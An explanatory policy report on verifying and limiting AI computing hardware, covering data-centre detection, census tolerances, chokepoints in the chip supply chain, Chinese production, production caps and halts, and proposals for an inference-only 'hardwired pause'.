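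The 10-megawatt figure comes from a test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It identified every facility in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are weak evidence for a precise limit. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

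Epoch AI's success in locating data centres is weak evidence of how well satellites would find them without other leads. Its *Methodology* for data centres describes how researchers usually learn of a site from company announcements, news reports or social media, and then study it with satellite images and permits. A census would look for sites that nobody had announced.

How much computing fits below the 10-megawatt line also depends on which chips a facility uses. By Epoch AI's estimates of power use, excluding cooling, 10 megawatts would run about 6,800 H100s, or enough of Nvidia's newer B200s to match the computing power of about 12,000 H100s.

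Utility records offer a second way to find data centres, which draw a high, steady load. But so do smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the American government has identified. Although searching the records requires the utility's cooperation, they provide an independent check, since a building that looks ordinary from above may use far more electricity than its apparent purpose requires.

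All of this assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten think that an owner who did try could hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although this would be difficult at the upper end. Informants and whistleblowers matter more in such cases, but a small site employs few people who could report it.

### How much error a census can tolerate

A census is accurate enough if nobody could break the agreement with the chips it missed. In the worst case one government controls all of them, which gives a simple test:

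**largest tolerable gap = hardware needed for a violation ÷ total stock**

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include thresholds. The table converts these into numbers of H100s. For limits on the size of a training run, the conversion assumes a six-month run at 40% of the chips' rated 16-bit speed.

| Threshold | Proposed by | H100s needed | Tolerable gap in a stock of 20.2 million |
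|---|---|---|---|
| Run of 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues | 160,000 | 0.8% |
| Site of 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Aguirre | 100,000 | 0.5% |
| Site of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | Miotti and colleagues | 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Run of 10²⁵ FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 1,600 | 0.008% |
| Run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 160 | 0.0008% |
| Monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 16 | 0.00008% |

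Smuggled chips alone make up 1.4% to 8% of the stock, which is more than any tolerance in the table. So a count based on today's records could not guarantee compliance with any of these limits.

The test is too strict when the missing chips belong to many owners who cannot or will not pool them. A million H100-equivalents divided equally among a hundred owners would give each 10,000, well short of what Aguirre's limits forbid. Satellites also make it harder to use hidden chips together. To keep every site too small for Clymer's program to recognise, someone with a million hidden H100-equivalents would have to spread them across about a hundred sites and train over slow links. A census combined with a physical search could therefore plausibly support a limit of about 100,000 H100-equivalents per site. It is doubtful that they could support a limit of 10,000, and for a limit of 1,000, inspectors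 would have to rely almost entirely on records and informants.

Any margin would shrink as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that these improvements cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. To keep restricting the same abilities, a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to fall to 10,000 in about two years at the slowest rate and about seven months at the fastest.

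## Where the chip supply chain can be monitored or stopped

Nearly all new AI chips pass through a few factories. A chip begins as a design, which a factory prints onto a silicon wafer with light. Other factories make the memory, a packaging plant joins it to the processor, and an assembler builds the finished part into a server. An inspector can count what enters and leaves each step. A government could stop production by closing just one step, provided nobody had stockpiled that step's output.

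### From design to server

Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to the If Anyone Builds It website's notes on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Google, AMD and Huawei design others. A design consists of computer files, so inspectors have little to count at this step. But they can learn from the files how large the processor should be and how much memory it needs, and can check later steps against those specifications.

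The next step is lithography, in which a machine projects a pattern onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The factory etches the pattern into the surface, then repeats the process for dozens of layers. The finest layers of the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Glass absorbs this light, so the machines direct it with extremely smooth mirrors, which ASML buys from the German company Zeiss. Inspectors could track every machine. ASML sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

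ASML also sold 85 deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that quarter. DUV is an older technology that prints coarser patterns. Of these machines, 45 were immersion models, which use a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Immersion machines can also produce AI chips, though more slowly and with more waste.

Most wafer fabrication for AI takes place at TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC earned a record 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce data in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Those figures include chips for phones, cars and household goods. For the most advanced processors, *If Anyone Builds It* puts TSMC's share at about 90%. TSMC makes most AI chips with a single family of processes, which probably only two or three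 plants can run.

An inspector at such a plant could count wafers and work out how many processors they should yield:

**usable dies = finished wafers × dies per wafer × yield**

A die is the piece of silicon that becomes one processor, and yield is the share of dies that work. A standard wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of an H100's, so a yield of 80% gives 48 working dies. A factory that falsely reported a yield of 70% could secretly keep six working dies per wafer, or 60,000 from 10,000 wafers. Inspectors would therefore also have to count the rejected dies and watch the factory destroy them.

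Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. In the second quarter, SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). A year earlier, SK hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so market shares can shift quickly among the three.

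Inspectors can also count processors by tracking deliveries of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study, that 13 million HBM stacks are enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, or about eight stacks each. A packaging plant that had received eight million stacks could therefore have finished at most a million of these chips. The check would miss designs like Groq's, which use no HBM.

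Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS, mounts them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with wiring fine enough to carry data between them at high speed. Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative of comparable scale or yield. Advanced packaging was in short supply in the second quarter, according to UDN's *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率* (2026). The finished package is the first object that an inspector could easily recognise as an AI chip, which makes packaging a natural stage for recording a serial number. TSMC both fabricates and packages many of the chips, so its records for the two steps are not independent of each other, but the memory makers' delivery records are independent of TSMC's.

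After the chips are tested, companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Supermicro mount them in servers. Inspectors could check the serial numbers of the chips in each server against the packaging plant's list. Server assembly has the most suppliers of any step, and another firm can take over if one stops. Chips also begin to scatter among buyers at this step, so inspectors would want a complete list of them beforehand.

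### How the steps compare as control points

The times in this table are rough inferences from the number of steps that remain, and they assume that nobody has stockpiled parts.

| Step | Main suppliers | Other uses | Time before a stoppage cuts AI chip output | Home governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, with mirrors from Zeiss | Phones, computers, ordinary memory | Years, because existing machines keep running | Netherlands, Germany |
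| Wafer fabrication | TSMC | Phones, computers | Months | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Few | Weeks to months | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Some other high-performance chips | Weeks | Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Many firms | All other servers | Weeks, until other firms take over | Many |

Memory and packaging are the most attractive places to stop production, because a stoppage there would take effect quickly and do relatively little damage outside AI. Closing TSMC's most advanced lines would also halt the supply of phone processors. Shared production lines matter less for monitoring, since inspectors can distinguish AI chips from other chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests monitoring processor fabrication, high-bandwidth memory and every later step,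 along with important equipment such as EUV machines.

Stockpiles can delay the effect of a stoppage by a year or more. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls, and relied on them through 2024 and 2025. On 2 December 2024, the United States announced controls on high-bandwidth memory and gave companies until the end of the month to comply. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China before the deadline. If a production limit were announced in advance, buyers would probably place similar orders.

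Cutting off the supply of new lithography machines would stop chip production only slowly, and buyers can prepare by stockpiling. China's two main memory companies have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A ban on maintenance would affect production sooner. IO+ claims that yields at Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's engineers, but gives no source for this.

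With so few suppliers, any limit would need the consent of a handful of governments. The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019 and the best DUV machines since 2023. In November 2026 it formally rejected the MATCH Act, an American bill that would extend the ban to most other DUV machines and to maintenance. If its allies did not follow, the bill would let Washington act alone under a rule that covers foreign products made with American technology. The Dutch government called this unacceptable. In December, Congress was still deciding whether to attach the bill to the annual defence budget.

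### What China can make without these suppliers

No official count of Huawei's AI chips exists, and independent forecasts for 2026 differed widely. Patel and colleagues expected a memory shortage to limit Huawei to between 250,000 and 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, down from 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's (2025) analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, used one million as its middle case for 2026.

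Evidence from 2026 suggests that output is substantial but well short of demand. Huawei says customers have deployed more than 1,000 of its Ascend 910C "super-nodes", according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each has the standard 384 chips, that is at least 384,000 chips, though some probably date from 2025. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the newer Ascend 950DT chips at one site, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* (2026).

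Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September that the company lacked the capacity "to even satisfy the demand in China" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, 2026). Inc. Russia (2026) reports secondhand that Huawei raised the 950DT's price by 60% because of component shortages.

Each 950DT performs about a thousand trillion 8-bit operations per second, half as many as an H100. DeepSeek's order would therefore add about 80,000 H100-equivalents. The 950DT's memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second is higher than the H100's, so it compares better with the H100 in inference than in training.

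SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's processors, has no EUV machines, so it uses DUV machines for work that TSMC does with EUV. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese factories have more than doubled their stock of DUV machines since the end of 2023, to 340 or more. Industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made this way at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, so a factory needs twice as many wafers for the same number of usable chips. An analyst at the broker Bernstein says Chinese manufacturers can no longer shrink their circuits with the tools they have.

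SMIC's revenue grew by 20% in the second quarter, to about $3 billion. Yet the three largest Chinese contract chipmakers together had 8.5% of the world market, down from 9.7% in 2022, according to UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). They mostly make older types of chip, so neither figure measures how many AI processors they produced. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

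That would be enough for far more AI chips than China can supply with memory. Its leading memory company, CXMT, had 9% of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). DRAM is the general type of memory from which HBM is built, but CXMT had shipped little HBM by late 2025. Patel and colleagues expected it to make about two million stacks in 2026, and calculated that Huawei could have built more than five million Ascend 910Cs with unlimited memory.

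DeepSeek's planned purchase alone equals more than half the number of chips that CXMT's memory was expected to support. Either the delivery will take more than a year, or Huawei has found more memory than expected. Huawei has begun designing its own memory, which may explain part of the difference.

### Is China catching up?

McGuire argues that the gap is widening. He calculates that even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, which he considers very aggressive assumptions, their total computing power would fall from 4% of Nvidia's output to 2%. Nvidia would both sell more chips and improve each one. Specifications that Tom's Hardware compiled in September support this. Nvidia's R200 and Huawei's 950DT were both due in the last quarter of 2026, and the R200 is 17.5 times as fast with 8-bit numbers.

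Critics argue that the controls both give China a reason to replace foreign suppliers and shield Chinese suppliers from foreign competition. Chinese toolmakers' share of chipmaking equipment sales in China has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Bernstein. Huawei has set up its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, and is building factories that by some reports could together outproduce SMIC. It has also moved up its next chip, the 960DT, which is twice as fast as the 950DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. Hindustan Times adds that sales to China help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead.

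ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, partly agrees with this argument. According to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'* (2026), he says that losing access to ASML's machines would give Chinese companies "a lot more motivation", but that a major Chinese competitor remains unlikely. He has a commercial interest in both claims, since the first discourages further bans and the second reassures investors.

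The controls may not have caused the rise of Chinese toolmakers. China wanted its own chip industry before 2022, and nobody can observe how fast its toolmakers would have grown without the controls. Continued sales of foreign machines to China would also make chip production less concentrated. China imported about 90 immersion DUV machines a year in 2024 and 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, and at that rate it could approach or reach parity with the United States in making AI chips within a decade. The case for controls on equipment therefore depends on whether China would take longer to develop its own machines than to fill factories with imported ones. Fouquet's assessment and the 40% yields suggest that it would.

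A limit on world chip production would have to include China. McGuire's percentages compare China's output with Nvidia's, but whether a limit works depends on the absolute number of chips made outside it. His middle forecast for 2027 is two million Ascend 950s, which he puts at about 1% of Nvidia's output. Those chips would amount to roughly a million H100-equivalents, ten times as many as Aguirre's proposal would allow at any one site. Inspectors would have to work inside SMIC's, CXMT's and Huawei's factories, and China would have to provide a complete list of them. Patel and colleagues describe a growing network of shell companies around Huawei's chip business, so other governments would probably want to check that list against deliveries of lithography machines.

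### Which limits need the chokepoints, and for how long

A production cap depends most on there being few suppliers, because inspectors would enforce it inside their factories. Rules that require inference-only chips or slower interconnect also need the manufacturers' cooperation, since designers have to build the restrictions into the chips. Factory delivery records would help enforce a holdings limit by showing where new chips went, but existing chips would still require a census. A facility limit depends least on the suppliers, because an inspector can measure a building's power and count its chips no matter who made them. If production spread to many countries, a facility limit would still work at known sites, but hidden sites would be easier to fill with chips.

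Barnett does not predict when the concentration will end, but he notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. He considers it unlikely that anyone will soon find a way to make AI chips without enormous factories. He thinks governments that lost the ability to track new production would find it difficult to regain, but less difficult than regaining control over a dangerous model after it has been trained, which he considers almost impossible. Because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, he recommends acting early. He would use export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep the supply chain narrow and, at a minimum, allow that equipment only into countries likely to accept inspection.

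New competitors will probably enter some steps of the supply chain sooner than others. TSMC's share of contract chipmaking rose by 2.3 percentage points in the year to the second quarter, and ASML still has no competitor in EUV lithography. Memory looks less secure as a point of control, since CXMT already makes ordinary DRAM in large quantities and could convert some of its lines to high-bandwidth memory.

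The concentration also matters less as the amount of hardware needed for a dangerous model falls. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today, and they expect this to remain true for some years. If better algorithms made simpler chips good enough, a smaller secret factory might become feasible. They still expect such a factory to be easier to find than a hidden data centre that could break the same limit.

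The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* treat chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. Under the draft treaty, member countries could normally sell one another AI chips, but sales of the machines that make them would not be approved by default. This is because chips are useful for only a few years, whereas a country that joined the treaty, built its own supply chain and then withdrew could keep making chips for many more.

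## Capping or halting chip production

Governments could limit the supply of new AI chips at the few factories that make them. They could stop production, set an annual quota, restrict how fast output grows, or close only the factories that inspectors cannot enter.

| Design | Suitable unit | Who holds the limit | Effect on the world's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt | Packaged chips, set at zero | Every factory, on its government's orders | Falls as old chips retire |
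| Annual quota | Total performance | Countries, which divide it among manufacturers | Moves towards a level that depends on the quota |
| Limit on growth | Total performance | Manufacturers, in proportion to past output | Keeps rising, but more slowly |
| Halt at uninspected factories | Packaged chips, set at zero | Each factory, until inspectors approve it | Depends on output at inspected factories |

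A full halt is the simplest rule because nobody has to agree on a cap or divide it up. Factories could keep making phone processors while inspectors checked that they made no AI chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that this would need only "fairly minimal monitoring" of a few key suppliers.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would keep chip factories open under inspection. According to the notes on If Anyone Builds It, a total ban on chip production is the fallback if governments cannot monitor it or prevent smuggling. A ban would deprive the world of chips it could have used for ordinary AI services.

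Governments could apply the same fallback to individual factories. But if inspectors cannot enter a factory, they cannot confirm that it has stopped, so other countries would have to enforce the halt by withholding machines, maintenance and memory.

A limit on growth is the least restrictive option for manufacturers. The computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If output could rise by only 20% a year, it would take almost four years to double. Manufacturers that expected such a limit would have a reason to produce as much as possible in the baseline year.

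### Wafers, chips or performance

Inspectors can count wafers easily, but a wafer quota would favour factories with high yields, which would put Chinese manufacturers at a disadvantage. A factory could also make more chips under the quota by improving its yield.

A quota on the number of packaged chips is easy to check against serial numbers but, like any limit on chip numbers, it allows more computing performance as chips improve. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years from the mid-2000s to 2025. At that pace, each year's chips are about 62% faster than the previous year's. A quota on total performance avoids this problem.

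Who holds the quota is partly a political choice. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would give quotas to countries or blocs, which would divide them among domestic manufacturers. If shares were based on past production, Taiwan would get most of the world's quota, and American designers such as Nvidia would have to compete for it. If designers held the quotas, they could move orders between factories, and inspectors would have to add up each designer's output across several plants.

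### How the stock responds

A production limit affects the stock of chips through two quantities, retirements and new production:

**next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − retirement rate) + new production**

Suppose, as an illustration, that the world has 20 million identical chips and retires 10% of them each year. If production stops completely, 18 million chips remain after one year, 16.2 million after two and about 11.8 million after five. If factories instead make 2 million chips a year, they replace the retired ones and the stock stays at 20 million.

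A cap on chip production can still allow the stock of chips to grow a great deal. Under any fixed quota, the stock moves towards annual production divided by the annual retirement rate. If 10% of chips are retired each year, a quota of 10 million chips a year would raise the stock to about 53 million after five years and eventually to 100 million.

Total computing power can also grow while the number of chips stays the same. If 2 million of 20 million chips were replaced each year, and each year's models were 62% faster than the last, the 20 million chips in use after five years would have the computing power of about 60 million of the original ones.

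The result of a halt depends heavily on the retirement rate:

| Retired each year | Average life | Stock after a five-year halt | Production that keeps the stock at 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 15.5 million | 1 million a year |
| 10% | 10 years | 11.8 million | 2 million a year |
| 20% | 5 years | 6.6 million | 4 million a year |
| 33% | 3 years | 2.6 million | 6.7 million a year |

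### How long AI chips last

Published estimates of chip lifetimes differ by years. About 9% of GPUs fail each year, according to David Bader, a data scientist quoted in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025). Another expert in the same article estimates their physical life at five to ten years and their economic life at three to five. An Alphabet engineer gave the shortest estimate, saying that heavily used GPUs typically last one to two years, or three at most. TrendForce, which reported the claim, warned that it needed confirmation.

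Large owners report much longer lives. According to Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server containing A100s, which Nvidia first sold in 2020. Google has said that some of its eight-year-old TPUs are still fully occupied. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, made a similar claim about six-year-old GPUs, according to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025). These companies have an interest in long lifetimes, because Nvidia wants buyers to see its chips as durable and cloud companies report higher profits when they spread a chip's cost over more years. SiliconANGLE describes six years as the emerging standard in cloud companies' accounts.

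Owners often retire chips before they break. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out that a working H100 loses nearly all its value once its electricity and cooling cost more than the market will pay for its output. Normally, newer and more efficient chips push down that market price. A halt would stop newer chips from arriving, so owners would probably run old ones until they failed. The illustrative 10% rate is therefore more plausible during a halt than today, when owners can buy better chips.

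The equation also assumes that chips retire at a constant rate, but most of the world's chips are less than two years old. If every chip lasted exactly six years, most of the stock would still be working four years into a halt, and all of it would have retired after six.

### What factories made in 2026

The chip designers that Epoch AI tracks sold more than 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million in the last quarter of that year, or 65.5% of the total for the companies in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which implies a quarterly total of about 4.5 million. If sales then grew at Epoch AI's rate of about 2.5 times a year, factories made roughly 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

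Adding this to the 20.2 million that existed at the end of 2025 gives about 53 million, close to the earlier projection of 50 million. Nvidia's data-centre revenue has also grown rapidly, reaching $107.6 billion in the quarter ending on 25 October, 110% more than a year earlier (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026).

A halt at the end of 2026 would therefore begin with far more hardware than the illustration assumes. If 10% were retired each year, 50 million H100-equivalents would fall to about 29.5 million after five years, well above the stock at the end of 2025. Falling to the 2025 level would take between eight and nine years. A quota that held the stock at 50 million would allow about 5 million new H100-equivalents a year, or 15% of the estimated output for 2026.

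### The call for a hardware moratorium

In 2026, supporters of a "hardware moratorium" proposed halting all production and sale of new AI accelerators for data centres. Governments would enforce the halt through export controls on EUV machines and agreements with chipmakers.

Supporters of limiting chip production argue that models anyone can download trail the most advanced ones by only three to 18 months. If safety rules covered just the leading companies, someone outside the rules would have an equally capable model within that time. A limit on hardware would apply to everyone, and chip factories are harder to hide than data centres. Supporters accept that a halt could cost trillions of dollars and cause a recession, but they expect the cost to rise as more of the economy comes to depend on AI. They are less sure when production should resume, but they would at least increase it gradually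 to avoid a sudden jump in computing power.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a more basic reason for stopping in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It believes developers are not on track to solve the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI reliably pursue its designers' goals, before they build AI that surpasses human abilities. The institute wants to halt frontier AI development, but its draft treaty permits monitored chip production.

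Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill in the American Congress that would pause construction of new data centres until laws address their harms, and ban exports of AI chips to countries without similar protections, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Factories could still make chips during the pause, and buyers could store them until construction resumed.

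### Do enough chips already exist?

Critics of a halt object that the world already has enough chips for dangerous training. The illustrative case supports this objection. If the 11.8 million chips left after five years were H100s, they could carry out more than 70 training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP at once, since each run needs about 160,000 H100s for six months. If 10% of the chips retired each year, the stock would take about 46 years from the start of the halt to fall below the number needed for one run. Even if a third retired each year, it would take about 12 years.

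A single company already has enough chips for many large training runs. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that one million could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time. OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, so a company in its position could also expand training during a halt in chip production by serving fewer customers.

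Supporters reply that a halt would still prevent the stock of chips from growing. At the recent growth rate of 2.6 times a year, a stock of 20 million chips would reach 135 million after two years. Under a halt, it would fall to 16.2 million, about an eighth as many. The halt would prevent much larger runs, although today's runs would remain possible.

Better algorithms would weaken that effect. At the slowest rate of improvement Barnett cites, the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls by two-thirds each year. The world's effective training capacity would then grow by a factor of 2.7 a year even if the chip stock fell by 10% a year, compared with 7.8 if the stock kept growing. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a halt, because researchers need chips to test them. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research computing for experiments and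 other research, not final training runs.

A production halt alone could slow frontier AI considerably, but it could not prevent training that is possible with existing chips. Governments that consider such training dangerous would also have to restrict the use of those chips.

### The Compute Pause Button

Al Ramiah and colleagues include that restriction in their "Compute Pause Button", a plan for stopping training runs above an agreed size. They wrote it for AI Safety Camp, a programme for volunteer researchers, and two of them belonged to the advocacy groups PauseAI and Think Safe AI. The plan combines controls built into chips, records of where chips go, and legal limits on production and exports. They argue that it is liable to fail if any of the three is missing.

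Production quotas serve mainly to slow growth and give regulators time to develop safety tests. Chipmakers would need a licence to produce above a set threshold, and a company that exceeded its quota or falsified its records could be fined, lose its licence or lose access to essential supplies. Each batch of wafers would be recorded in a tamper-proof digital ledger. Inspectors would compare the ledger with factory output and shipping data, and would audit factories much as drug regulators do.

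Offline licensing is the closest thing in the plan to an off switch. Each chip would be allowed a fixed number of calculations, after which it would stop or slow down severely until its owner obtained a new licence. Regulators could refuse to issue one during a pause. Licences could be delivered on physical media, so the system would work on chips with no internet connection. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that a version running in a chip's built-in software could be ready within a year. A well-funded owner might break that version, and tamper-proof hardware would need several years of research.

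Al Ramiah and colleagues draw on three precedents for quotas. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets annual production quotas for controlled drugs, OPEC coordinates its members' oil output, and a 1933 American law used subsidies and penalties to reduce harvests. The drug quotas are the closest match in form, but they start from an estimate of legitimate medical need. A chip regulator would struggle to make a similar estimate because the same chip can be used by a hospital one month and for a prohibited training run the next. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not propose a size for the quota, and they acknowledge that their plan assumes political will and international cooperation that do not yet exist.

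### How a production limit could fail

Manufacturers could switch production to chips the rule doesn't cover. Fortune (2025) notes that even the graphics processors in games consoles can run AI, and that networks could pool idle chips in homes and offices. Such networks are slower than a data centre, so the larger danger is that a manufacturer redesigns a gaming or workstation chip for servers. Inspectors could look for unusual memory capacity or a jump in sales. Data-centre products bring in about 93% of Nvidia's revenue, so a large shift into its other products would be easy to notice.

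Production could also move to manufacturers that the agreement does not cover. The United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Cambricon sold 110,000 of its main AI chip that year, up from about 25,000 in 2024, and thinks the ban probably contributed. Each of these chips has only about a quarter of the computing power of an H100, so the increase added little computing power, but Cambricon reportedly aimed to sell 500,000 chips in 2026.

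Stockpiling before the start date could do more damage. If a halt took effect a year after its announcement and sales kept growing at their recent rate, factories would add about 80 million H100-equivalents to a stock of 50 million. If 10% of the stock were then retired each year, the halt would have to last about nine years to bring it back to 50 million. Samsung's rush to ship memory to China before the December 2024 deadline suggests that companies would use the time they were given.

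Rising orders for parts would be one sign that manufacturers were stockpiling before a cap, but ordinary growth can cause a similar rise. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and production capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months of 2026, when there was no cap to anticipate. The company attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts. Governments could reduce the incentive to stockpile by deducting chips made after a cap is announced, or after some earlier date, from each manufacturer's later quota.

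Undeclared production is easier to detect because a factory needs supplies in proportion to its output. Al Ramiah and colleagues would track chipmaking machines, photomasks (plates carrying the patterns that lithography machines project onto wafers), specialised gases and packaging equipment. Inspections would be justified if a factory bought more than its declared output required, or if wafer batches were missing from the ledger.

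A long halt could also erode the skills needed to restart. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* estimates that even an advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain. Restarting existing factories should be faster, and lithography engineers could keep their skills by working on phone processors. The skills most at risk are in high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which have fewer customers outside AI. Early signs of lost skills would include engineers leaving, cancelled equipment orders and suppliers exiting the business.

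Governments may disagree about whether a slow restart of chip production is a drawback. It would hinder a sudden breakout by a country that abandoned the agreement, but it would also make a mistaken halt harder to reverse. A small quota would keep some production lines and their engineers at work, though it would also lead to a larger stock of chips.

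## Allowing only chips that cannot train new models

A production quota restricts ordinary users of AI along with frontier developers. In October 2026 the Working Group on AI Pause Feasibility proposed a "hardwired pause", which would separate training from inference in the hardware itself. The group has more than two dozen researchers and is led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at Berkeley.

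Weinberg's *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (2026) quotes the group's definition, under which factories would stop making training-capable chips and make inference-only chips instead. These chips would run approved models quickly and efficiently but would have no practical use for training new frontier models, "even if stolen".

### The plan in order

The plan assumes that world leaders would prefer to pause if they were confident that others were pausing too, or that they would detect cheating in reasonable time. On that assumption, the group concludes that a pause of at least ten years is feasible. Holliday told Nautilus, a science magazine, that a full ten-year pause would require both the United States and China to take part. Each country would have to be able to verify that the other was complying, but they would not need to trust each other.

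First, governments would halt production of training-capable chips through the few suppliers that chipmakers depend on. In an opinion article in Mint, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen, another member of the group, describe controls on sales of training-capable chips, advanced lithography machines and rare earths. A single extreme ultraviolet machine would be hard to deliver in secret because it fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

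Factories would then start making inference-only chips. Until they had made enough, the world would have to run its AI services on existing chips. Governments would register the vast majority of these through a census and verify that nobody was training new frontier models on them.

As inference-only chips became plentiful, governments would phase out the old chips so that nobody could use them to restart the race. If factories could make inference-only chips as fast as they made AI chips in 2026, they would need about a year and a half to replace a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents. Designing the new chips would take additional time.

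The pause would then continue for about a decade, or longer if training methods improved slowly. The Mint article also suggests "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared projects that others could inspect.

Governments could stop training sooner, and without new hardware, by requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests this as a stopgap until more elaborate rules are ready. But companies would keep their training-capable chips and could resume training as soon as the requirement lapsed, which the hardwired pause is meant to prevent.

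### What training needs that inference does not

In inference, data passes through a model's layers in one direction, and the weights stay the same. Training begins with this forward pass, then compares the model's answer with the correct one. A backward pass works through the layers in reverse and calculates how a small change in each weight would have affected the error. To do this, the chips must keep the intermediate values each layer produced during the forward pass. The chips then adjust all the weights slightly and start again with new data.

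The table compares the two tasks for a model with a trillion 16-bit weights that uses every weight for every word. The training figures are based on a common method that keeps about 16 bytes of data per weight.

| Requirement | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per word | About 2 trillion | About 6 trillion |
| Memory for the weights and their updates | About 2 terabytes | About 16 terabytes |
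| H100s needed to hold that memory | 25 | 200 |
| Intermediate values | A record of the current text | Values from every layer, until the backward pass |
| Weights | Fixed | Changed at every step |
| Data exchange | Among the chips that hold one copy of the model | Among all the chips in the run |

Training is hard to divide into independent jobs because the chips have to exchange data. As Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains, they can calculate in parallel within each step, but they all have to share their results before the next step can begin. A chatbot company, by contrast, can run thousands of copies of a model without any data passing between them.

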